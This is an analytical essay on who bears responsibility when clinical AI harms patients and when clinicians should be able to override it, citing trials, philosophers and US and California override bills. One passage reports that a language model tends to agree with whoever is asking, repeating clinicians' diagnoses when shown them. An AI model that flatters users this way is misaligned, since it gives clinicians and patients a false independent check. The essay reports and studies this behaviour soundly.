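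Myers and his colleagues cite research in which people held physicians more liable for harm involving AI than they held hospitals, vendors or regulators. Healthcare in Europe reports their prediction that liability will depend on whom society considers at fault. If they are right, courts as well as newspapers could treat doctors as Elish's crumple zone, and doctors would become the "liability sink" that Britain's Medical Protection has warned about. The Myers article is a viewpoint with no new data on how often this happens. The mock-jury studies give the prediction some support, since jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed more harshly when AI had flagged it.

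They propose that hospitals help doctors judge the tool by giving them checklists, recording what happened when they followed or rejected its advice, sharing the patterns with them, and letting them practise on simulated patients. If the records showed that most of the 5 cases involved kidney failure, a doctor could get close to 95 by overruling the tool only for those patients. The American Society of General Internal Medicine's more ambitious *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* reject the assumption that physicians will notice AI's errors, and argue that physicians should be able to trust AI as pilots trust GPS. It is fair to ask this of developers, but the Air France pilots also had instruments they could normally trust.

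### Did the managers choose the risk?

Many philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, sets out the argument that Tigard and others make about medicine. On this view, people who use AI help to cause what follows and should consider its opacity before using it. Doctors' own reasoning is often opaque too, and nobody excuses them for that. Ezio Di Nucci adds that a person who delegates a task stays responsible for the result.

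In the invented case, the hospital, not the nurse, delegated the decision when a committee bought the model and attached the protocol. Whether the committee deserves blame depends on what it could have known. Suppose the protocol saves 30 patients and kills 5 each year, and 4 of the 5 had visible signs of a weak heart. If nurses could withhold fluid from such patients until a doctor came, those 4 would live, but one patient with sepsis would die of the delay.

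- Net lives saved without the exception: 30 − 5 = 25
- Net lives saved with the exception: 29 − 1 = 28

Matthias wrote in a footnote that a statistic about a machine's performance doesn't rule out errors and so can't settle who is responsible. But the committee could be to blame without knowing which patients would die. If it had these figures, or would have found them by reasonably checking its own records, it is to blame for keeping a rule that led to three more deaths a year. The man with swollen ankles is one of the four, so Tigard's side is right about him.

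The fifth patient is a harder case because he had no signs of a weak heart, the alert was a false alarm, and the committee would have been right to keep the protocol for people like him. One way to deny that there is a responsibility gap here is to argue that nobody did wrong, as when a patient dies of an unforeseeable reaction to a well-chosen drug. Lang and colleagues object that this argument relies on the assumption that meeting the accepted standard of care is morally enough. In their example, a radiologist thinks a tumour is malignant but defers to a more accurate AI, which turns out to be wrong, and the patient dies. It is hard to blame anyone for this death, but it would be just as hard if the radiologist had deferred to a more experienced colleague. The gap in such cases is real, but it existed in medicine long before AI.

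### Sharing the blame

Blame is often hard to assign because too many people contributed to the outcome. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes this problem from a true responsibility gap, using the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman was asleep and had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no light to warn the captain. The chapter argues that with so many people involved, it is very hard to know how much each was responsible, but that doesn't mean nobody was.

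Unlike damages, shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two people each do something wrong, neither is less to blame because the other also did wrong. So the committee can't reduce its own blame by blaming the nurse.

| | Control | Knowledge | Blame for the man's death |
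| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | Could refuse, at risk to her job | Suspected a weak heart | A little, if any |
| Doctor on call | Could cancel, once reached | None until she called | None |
| Hospital committee | Wrote the protocol | Had the records, or could get them | Most |
| Developer | Built and tested the model | Knew the false-alarm rate | Some, if it hid the rate or knew the protocol was unsafe |

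The committee's members might each have a decent excuse. Perhaps the heart specialists knew about the four deaths, the IT department knew which alerts had come first, and the nursing managers knew that staff were afraid to refuse, but no one knew all three. The hospital as an organisation could still have put these facts together, and part of its job is to hold meetings where that happens. In that case, it seems right to blame the hospital, even if no single member deserves much blame.

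Giving the software a share of the blame would achieve nothing. Blame only makes sense if its target can be affected by it, as *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues, and the software can't feel ashamed or lose anything. A hospital can't feel ashamed either, but it can lose money, patients and its licence, and the people who run it can feel ashamed. The danger in blaming the hospital collectively is that these people will escape blame themselves. A manager who read about the four deaths and did nothing is personally to blame.

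### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Lang and colleagues accept that gaps in responsibility exist and want people to fill them voluntarily. Developers would take responsibility for anticipating where an AI tool will fail and preventing repeat failures, while hospitals and their staff would take responsibility for explaining its advice to patients and answering for the harm. In their example, the radiologist tells the patient that he relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed.

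They argue that these people aren't to blame for the tool's error but did choose to use a tool whose workings they couldn't see. That choice is a good reason for the developer and the hospital to take responsibility. It doesn't apply to the nurse, who had no say in the purchase. If the hospital sent her to apologise on its behalf, it would be making her its crumple zone again. She would also be taking a legal risk, because most American states keep a clinician's expressions of sympathy out of evidence but only a few protect an admission of fault.

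In this case, preventing a repeat is mainly the hospital's job, because only the hospital can change the protocol. Even if the developer retrained the model, the next false alarm would still trigger two litres of fluid.

Lang and colleagues describe refusing to take responsibility as wrong but not blameworthy, a category they borrow from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. That judgment gives a company with shareholders little reason to take responsibility. A promise made beforehand works better because a patient can hold the company to it. Digital Diagnostics, for example, accepted liability for its eye test before any patient was harmed.

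### The duty to answer

Maximilian Kiener thinks people can owe an explanation for harm even when they deserve no blame. He starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and drove on. Kiener argues that a person must answer for harm if she helped cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The driver meets both conditions. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that a stranger left behind it meets only the first, because people have no general duty to watch for vases behind doors.

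Kiener's argument for the rule relies on the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father can't take his children to the beach as he promised, his reason for taking them remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. In the same way, a hospital that has failed to protect a patient still has reason to tell the family the truth, help them with their losses and protect the next patient.

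Under this rule, nearly everyone in the table owes the man's family an answer. The nurse can say briefly that she was worried, called the doctor, and followed the protocol because she couldn't tell whether the alert was right. The committee would need a longer answer because it has to explain why the protocol had no exception. The fifth patient's family is also owed an answer, so this reply covers even the one case where no one is to blame. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap.

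He and Matthias disagree less than that suggests. Matthias acknowledged that "responsible" can mean either being able to explain oneself or deserving resentment and blame, and his argument mostly undermines the second. Giubilini argues that people who deny the gap on these grounds must mean that doctors are answerable, whether or not they are to blame.

Having many people take responsibility can also cause problems. A family could hear apologies from a nurse, a doctor, two managers and a software company, none of whom can fully explain the death. Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first, but in practice the family will meet the nurse first because she was at the bedside. A hospital could also use a sincere explanation to avoid a harder question. For example, it could tell the man's family only that the alert was a rare false alarm, without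 mentioning the other three patients with weak hearts.

### What a signature adds

After the man's death, the hospital might decide that a human should approve every alert. Before starting the fluid, a nurse would have to click a box stating that she had assessed the patient and agreed with the treatment. She would still have the same half-hour, the same unexplained score and the same fear of refusing. If another patient died, the record would name the nurse who approved the fluid, but no one would have gained any control over whether it was given.

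*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician can't transfer her accountability to a tool that lacks the capacity for moral judgement. That is true, but it doesn't make the nearest clinician responsible for everything the tool gets wrong. Whoever signs off on a decision can always be blamed for it, but she is responsible only if she could have refused and knew enough to decide whether she should.

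Suppose instead that the nurse could withhold the fluid until a doctor arrived, without risking her job, and that the screen showed which signs had set off the alert and a warning that fluid is dangerous for a weak heart. If she then clicked the box without looking at the patient's ankles, she would deserve the blame.

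## Should a clinician have the final word?

Letting a nurse withhold fluid protects patients only if nurses who do so are right often enough. Most hospitals assume that they are. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, disputed this in *JAMA*. They argue in the essay, which Khosla Ventures has republished, that AI working alone is likely to give better care than doctors or doctors helped by AI, at least in thinking tasks such as diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, who heads the AMA, as replying that "physicians have to be in the loop." He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to treat them in an emergency room. He may be right, but patients'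 preferences aren't evidence of who would treat them better.

### What a clinician can add

However accurate a model is, it can use only what somebody has entered in the record. Adam Hart refused to give fluids to the dialysis patient in Nevada because he saw a catheter below her collarbone, and the nurse in the last invented case had noticed swollen ankles. At three in the morning, with half an hour to start the fluid, it is safer to let the nurse act on what she saw than to have her type it in and let the software recalculate.

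Many decisions also have more than one reasonable answer. Parsons, in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems*, accepts that AI matches or beats doctors at some diagnosis, but thinks doctors are still better at deciding what to do next. He gives the example of two 68-year-old men who have just learned they have early prostate cancer. One might accept a risk of incontinence to be rid of the tumour, while the other might prefer monitoring. A doctor who has talked to both men can recommend a different option to each, though software could too if someone asked them what they preferred and entered their answers.

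A colleague can question a clinician, whose answer may reveal a mistake in time to correct it. The clinician can also answer to the family afterwards. An LLM can answer questions, but it tends to agree with whoever is asking. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases in which a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them and 3% of the time if it hadn't. A doctor who shares her theory before asking for the model's opinion may therefore not get an independent one.

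The argument I find hardest to dismiss, if one may put it impersonally, concerns errors that a shared system repeats.

A flawed model harms patients at every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's mistaken habit harms only her own patients. Suppose a model misjudges one rare condition, and 300 hospitals using it each see two patients with that condition a year. If clinicians always follow the model, it gets all 600 patients wrong and nobody has a reason to investigate. If clinicians object in just one case in ten, the developer receives 60 complaints a year about the same condition. A clinician's objection can therefore help other patients even if the clinician is less accurate than the model, provided somebody collects the objections.

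Giving a clinician the final word works only if clinicians and the model make different mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and so are some patients' cases. Tumours that radiologists struggle to diagnose on mammograms also tend to be difficult for AI.

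### The case against a human veto

Clinicians can misuse a veto by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking those policies require. He also warned that a human overseer lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for harm the algorithm causes. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and few hospitals could produce such evidence about their own doctors.

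Emanuel and Khosla go further, relying on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, according to Medical Economics. Adding AI tended to help where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, people who worked with it tended to do worse than the AI alone. The second result is largely to be expected, since someone who often overrules a better judge will usually make the results worse. But the average may not hold in a particular hospital, because a doctor who is less accurate overall can still improve the results if she overrules the AI only in the cases she understands better.

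### Doctors, AI and the two together

The dispute grew out of a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians used an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the LLM and 74% without it. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. One explanation was that the doctors hadn't learned to use it well.

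Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested that explanation with 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with the clinician's. Clinicians using ordinary references scored 75%. Those who answered before consulting the AI scored 82%, and those who could use it from the start scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Neither figure differed significantly from the assisted clinicians' scores, but the researchers scored only 30 of the AI's answers, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

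Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found a clearer gap in a larger trial, which they ran in April 2026 and added to *First, do NOHARM*, a paper first posted in 2025. They gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each, based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The physicians could use no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the last two. AI improved their treatment plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone.

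In the transcripts, physicians who used the AI sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans, which may explain their lower scores. Adding all its suggestions to their plans would have produced higher scores than either their actual plans or the AI's responses to their messages, so the doctors were contributing something the AI had missed. The scoring may exaggerate their shortfall, because it rewarded complete written plans, and a busy doctor may not write down follow-up advice that she would give anyway.

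*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare rules for who has the final word. For each of 16 written questions, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries gave an answer, saw an AI tool's answer with its sources, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right in 521 of 736 decisions. The tool was right in 171 decisions where the physician had been wrong, and wrong in 48 where the physician had been right, so on its own it would have been right in 644 (521 − 48 + 171).

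| Whose answer counts | Right out of 736 |
| --- | --- |
| The physician's, without the tool | 521 (70.8%) |
| The physician's, after seeing the tool's answer | 608 (82.6%) |
| The tool's | 644 (87.5%) |
| Whichever of the two was right | 692 (94.0%) |

The physicians improved greatly with the tool, but they would have improved more by copying its answers. The last row shows how much they could still have contributed if someone could tell when they were right to disagree with it.

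In the other 44 decisions, both were wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 27 times, so their errors overlapped 1.6 times as often as chance predicts. Amoei and colleagues want every hospital to measure this overlap on its own cases before buying a tool, and suggest 1.2 times the chance rate as a possible limit. Measuring the overlap is a good idea, but the limit looks too strict because it would rule out a tool that raised these physicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points.

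Specialists can also benefit from AI advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) analyses 5,264 readings that pathologists made with AI help. In 9.1% of them, the pathologist corrected a wrong diagnosis, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse. However, the advice in all these trials was usually good, and a clinician's veto matters most when the advice is bad.

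### What happens when the AI is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists thought an AI product was suggesting how suspicious each image was, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

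The radiologists probably trusted the system more because its first ten suggestions were good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A hospital that introduces a tool on easy cases may therefore lead its staff to stop checking the tool's suggestions.

Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received ChatGPT-4o's advice on six written cases. The others received the same advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases,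 scores on them fell by about 28 points on average. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

Showing sources can make bad advice more convincing. In the dermatology study, when the tool was wrong and none of its citations seemed to support its answer, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept the right one in only 8 of 23. The samples are small, but the difference is very large. A doctor who checks the sources, as most hospitals would ask her to, may end up more confident in a mistake.

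A warning about the particular case may work better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light signal showing how three other models rated its advice on that case. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. However, the researchers had planted the errors, and the other models might not flag an error they would also make.

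Another common proposal is to ask clinicians to slow down, which the safety report lists as a possible remedy. But Amoei and colleagues cite a trial of medical students in which a technique meant to force them to think more carefully did not reduce diagnostic errors.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A clinician can't catch a machine's errors if she has forgotten how to do the task. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

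That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 1,000 examined. The doctors may well have come to depend on the AI, but the study wasn't a randomised comparison of the two periods. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which was also below the old rate. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier, and either would explain part of the fall without any loss of skill.

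Both sides use doctors' loss of skill as an argument. Emanuel and Khosla expect it to widen the gap between doctors and AI, which would make doctors less useful as a check. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, feared that malpractice law would lead to diagnosis by machines alone, and proposed changing the standard of care to keep physicians meaningfully involved in diagnosis. Their proposal would preserve some skill, but only if physicians form their own judgment instead of just approving the AI's output.

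Hospitals could have doctors treat some patients without AI to keep in practice, but those patients might get worse care. If AI helps doctors find adenomas in three more of every 100 patients, doctors doing 1,000 examinations without it would miss adenomas in 30 more people. Doctors could instead practice on recorded examinations with known results, which wouldn't put patients at risk, although watching a recording doesn't teach a doctor to handle the instrument.

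### When a veto leaves more errors

A doctor who catches half of an AI's errors can still increase the total number of errors. In an invented example, the AI makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases. The doctor corrects 40 of them but also wrongly reverses 5% of the 920 correct answers, which adds 46 new errors and brings the total to 86.

- AI errors that she misses: 40
- Correct answers that she reverses: 920 × 0.05 = 46
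- Errors in total: 86

The patients would have been slightly better off without her. If she wrongly reversed only 3% of the correct answers, she would add about 28 errors and leave about 68 in total, fewer than the AI's 80. She would break even if she wrongly reversed 40 of the 920 correct answers, or 4.3%. If all errors are equally bad, her veto helps when more than half of her reversals are right.

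The break-even point falls as the AI improves. If it made only 20 errors and she still caught half, she would add more errors than she corrected by reversing more than about 1% of its correct answers. A doctor whose overrides once protected patients can therefore start to harm them on balance when the hospital installs a better model, even if her judgment hasn't changed.

The dermatology study gives some idea of real rates. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 decisions where the tool was wrong (34%), and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). To match the tool's overall accuracy, they would have had to keep the second rate to about 5%, less than half of what it was. They were answering exam-style questions, so they may have had less reason to be careful than they would with a patient.

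Some errors do more harm than others, however. Suppose that 20 of the AI's 80 errors are serious and that a serious error does ten times as much harm as a minor one. One doctor reverses too many correct answers but catches 16 of the serious errors because they contradict what she sees at the bedside. A second doctor reverses fewer correct answers but catches only five of the serious errors, and ten of her own mistakes are serious because they delay urgent treatment.

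| | Serious errors | Minor errors | All errors | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 20 | 60 | 80 | 260 |
| Doctor who reverses 5% but catches the serious errors | 4 | 82 | 86 | 122 |
| Doctor who reverses 3% but misses most serious errors | 25 | 43 | 68 | 293 |

The first doctor leaves more errors than the AI but less than half the harm. If a trial reported only accuracy, its readers would wrongly prefer the second doctor, who leaves fewer errors but more harm.

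Which doctor is more typical probably depends on the kind of mistake the AI makes. An order for two litres of fluid is easy to notice, and a nurse who can see that the patient's heart is weak may well stop it. But Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of the severe errors in AI advice were omissions, such as a test that the AI never suggested. A doctor who only approves or rejects recommendations will not catch these errors, because nothing on the screen looks wrong, so she also has to work out her own plan.

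### From written cases to the bedside

Written cases leave out the clinician's best argument for having the final word, which is the ability to examine a patient and decide which facts matter. Somebody has already done both, so a doctor reading the case can't notice a catheter that the text omits. However, the doctors in these trials had time to think and no other patients waiting, so the trials may make doctors look better than they are at the end of a night shift. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) fairly compares such cases to licensing examinations, which isolate reasoning but don't cover the whole of practice.

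*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI assistant under conditions closer to real care, using simulated consultations in which doctors had to gather the information themselves. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without the assistant and 75% with it, about the same improvement as on written cases.

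The best evidence from real patients comes from a Kenyan trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an LLM that checked their notes, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the LLM and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the LLM, but the true effect could have been anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

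The clinicians with the LLM did write better notes and treatment plans. Sumant Ranji, a physician who also worked on the NOHARM study, argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that medicine's long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution about Emanuel and Khosla's prediction. The Kenyan results support his caution, because the plans improved more clearly than the patients' health did. However, most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so no tool could have improved outcomes much.

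Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's most serious alerts and judged its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. They presumably couldn't see good reasons that clinicians didn't record, but unrecorded reasons are unlikely to explain most of the 716. In these clinics, rejecting good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

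Another trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that specialists blindly copied the chatbot's reports. The researchers couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of specialists who had received a report from the notes of those who hadn't. This may be because the specialists thought for themselves or because they barely read the reports.

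The Kenyan trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the clinicians' vetoes helped. The claim that AI does better without a doctor is based mainly on written cases. Newer models probably do better on those cases than the models in these trials, but that doesn't show they would have noticed the catheter in Hart's patient.

### Who decides when they disagree?

Who has the final word often doesn't matter much. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of visits for common acute complaints in which doctors and an AI gave different advice 199 times. In 88 of those cases, neither recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. In the other 111, the doctor gave the worse advice 71 times and the AI 40 times. The study covered a narrow range of patients, so those proportions may not hold elsewhere.

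Disagreements are difficult when waiting is dangerous. In another invented case, a 62-year-old woman reaches a small hospital at four in the morning, two hours after she lost the ability to speak or lift her right arm. If a clot is causing her stroke, a drug can dissolve it and works better the sooner she gets it, but the drug could kill her if her brain is bleeding. The hospital's software flags a small bleed on her scan, but the emergency physician thinks the bright spot is a harmless calcium deposit.

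The simplest rule is that the physician decides. It is fast, and disagreeing with an accurate tool isn't negligent in itself, as Berz argues. But an emergency physician reads far fewer brain scans than a radiologist, and she is looking at the same image as the software. Hart had much better grounds for refusing, because he had seen something the software apparently hadn't taken into account. A clinician's objection should count most when it rests on information the software lacks. If the emergency physician knew that a scan from last year showed the same spot in the same place, she would have a strong reason to give the drug.

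The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed in 2022 that a doctor who disagrees with an AI should call in a second doctor. Amoei and colleagues recommend the same, but add that the second clinician should judge independently. In the example with 80 AI errors, the doctor who reversed 5% of the correct answers overruled the AI 86 times, rightly in 40 cases and wrongly in 46. Suppose a second doctor reviews all 86 cases and picks the better answer three times out of four.

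- AI errors that the first doctor never questioned: 40
- Good reversals that the second doctor rejects: 10
- Bad reversals that the second doctor approves: about 12
- Errors in total: about 62

The two doctors now do better than the AI alone, but this requires 86 consultations. They still miss the 40 errors that the first doctor accepted, because no disagreement triggered a review.

For the woman with the stroke, it is worth waiting up to ten minutes for a remote radiologist to look at the scan. But the hospital needs to decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers. Without a time limit, the rule is the same one that left the woman with meningitis waiting four hours for a pharmacist.

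Another possible rule is to take the safer or more reversible action until someone can settle the disagreement. It works well for meningitis, since staff can watch for a reaction to the first dose of an antibiotic and withhold further doses, but they can't undo a four-hour delay. It also works for the man with the swollen ankles if a doctor can reach him within minutes. It doesn't help the woman with the stroke, because a fatal bleed and dead brain tissue are both irreversible.

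The rule also fails if people assume that doing nothing is safe. Wu and colleagues calculated that taking no action would have the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst AI model they tested. The physician who withholds the clot-dissolving drug is also making a risky decision, even though her patient's chart will show only a stroke.

The last option is to let the software overrule the clinician in narrow tasks where good trials support it. For the stroke patient, a trial would have to show that patients do better when the software's flag blocks the drug, counting those who lose their speech because of a false alarm. Evidence that the software detects bleeding better than emergency physicians do wouldn't be enough. Until a trial shows this benefit, the software should prompt a call to the radiologist and leave the drug available.

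Insulin pumps come much closer to meeting that standard, because a randomised trial supports them and they can correct a mistake at the next glucose reading. The eye test for diabetes is justified instead because clinic staff who overruled it would be guessing.

A machine that prevails also needs a limit on how long it can withhold treatment, like the two-hour limit on Medtronic's early pump.

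## What gives a clinician real power to override?

A hospital can formally give its clinicians the final say and still leave them unable to use it. The physician who ordered ceftriaxone for the woman with meningitis was free to choose the antibiotic, but she couldn't get past the block. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, could ignore his alert and not give the fluid, but he risked discipline for it. American legislators have mostly addressed the kind of employer pressure Hart faced, while European law deals more with software design, which was the physician's problem.

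### The Right to Override Act

U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (2025) on 9 October 2025. It went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the official record shows no action since. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. MeriTalk reports that Markey told a hearing about nurses who couldn't override software without permission from a supervisor "three floors away".

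The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* defines an override as a decision contrary to the software's output. It would require employers to have a policy that lets health professionals override "in a timely manner" if they judge, within their scope of practice, that doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The bill covers software that applies clinical guidelines as well as models that learn from data, so it could include a fixed rule like the warfarin block in Philadelphia.

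The definition has a gap because, read literally, it counts a clinician's decision as an override even if the order stays blocked. The meningitis physician would have overridden the software at nine o'clock, when she decided to give a drug it had scored as unsafe, but that decision did nothing for her patient while the order was blocked. A court would probably read the duty to allow an override as including a way to carry it out, but the bill doesn't make this explicit, and it never defines "timely".

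Employers would also have to tell staff about the software and their power to override it, and train them in its limits, its possible biases and when an override is appropriate. Each employer would need a committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, including union members where staff have a union. The committee would meet at least every three months and report problems, such as outputs that staff repeatedly have to override.

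The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, discipline, worse shifts, poor performance reviews and the loss of admitting privileges, which matter to physicians the hospital doesn't employ. It also protects people who work for insurers. An employee reviewing rehabilitation claims could depart from a program's forecast without losing her job for it, which California's SB 1120 doesn't expressly guarantee. The ban would not give the patient's own doctor any power over the insurer's decision.

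The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation of the retaliation rules and up to $769,870 for a repeat violation. The professional could also sue for up to three times her losses, and a court could add $5,000 to $20,000 if her employer had punished an override, or $10,000 to $100,000 if it had retaliated against her for reporting a violation.

These remedies protect a clinician's job better than they protect her ability to override. She can sue a hospital that punishes her, but if the hospital gives her no way past a block, she can only complain to the health department, which could impose civil penalties, or hope that a state attorney general takes up the case. Her patient couldn't sue under the bill either, but could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

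The bill gives no protection from malpractice claims over an override, which is right for patients but awkward for hospitals. Whether an override is protected depends on the professional's own judgment, so a hospital might have to pay for an employee's careless override and still be unable to discipline her for it. It could discipline her for something else, such as failing to examine the patient. But if she complained to the Labor Department, the burden of proof would follow an aviation whistleblower law. Once she showed that the override had contributed to her punishment, the hospital would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

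### California signed one bill and vetoed the other

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and vetoed AB 2575. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars them from letting AI perform a licensed clinical function independently or direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

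It seems unclear what the ban will stop. World Journal reports that neither the author's spokesman nor the nurses' union gave an example of a current use that it would prohibit. It might cover the autonomous eye test for diabetes. A clinic might comply by having a doctor adopt each result, but a family doctor who can't read a retina couldn't check the result before signing it.

Enforcement is weak. The state's medical boards can act against a physician who breaks the law, and a licensing board can seek an injunction if the violation amounts to practising without a licence. A hospital whose software holds urgent orders all night is not obviously practising without a licence. The duty to take reasonable steps may therefore matter most in lawsuits, where a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done.

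The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" her override of the software or her reliance on it. The protection for reliance, which the federal bill lacks, matters to a nurse whose employer blames her for following a bad alert. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that told them to defer to the software.

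The bill would also have stopped anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed clinical AI from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause. If a court accepts that argument, the developer pays nothing, however bad its software was. Without that argument, a jury could put most of the fault on the clinician, but the developer would pay for its own share. Developers could still have disputed causation and shown that they took precautions, such as warning the hospital about the software's limits.

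This part would probably have changed less than its supporters hoped. American courts normally treat a later mistake as a superseding cause only if it was hard to foresee, and it is easy to foresee that a busy clinician will accept the system's recommendation. The change would mainly have saved patients the cost of arguing this point.

### Why nurses wanted AB 2575 and hospitals didn't

In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Liz Ortega, the bill's author, said health workers face a "double bind" because they take the blame if they follow a bad output and risk retaliation if they override it. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association, which co-sponsored the bill, said nurses have a professional duty to speak up for patients but often can't check how a tool reached its answer. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the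 California Nurses Association, called nurses the last line of defence for their patients.

Hospitals worried that they would lose control of bad overrides. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition of physicians, hospitals and insurers, warned that workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override without review or supervision. It also argued that a hospital could be held liable for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. Yet a month earlier, the association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) had argued that clinicians already have full authority over care decisions.

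Those two positions are consistent only if full authority includes being answerable to someone afterwards. That is sensible, and the final bill mostly allowed it. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who dismissed a sepsis alert without seeing the patient, because skipping the examination breaches the standard of care whatever the software recommended.

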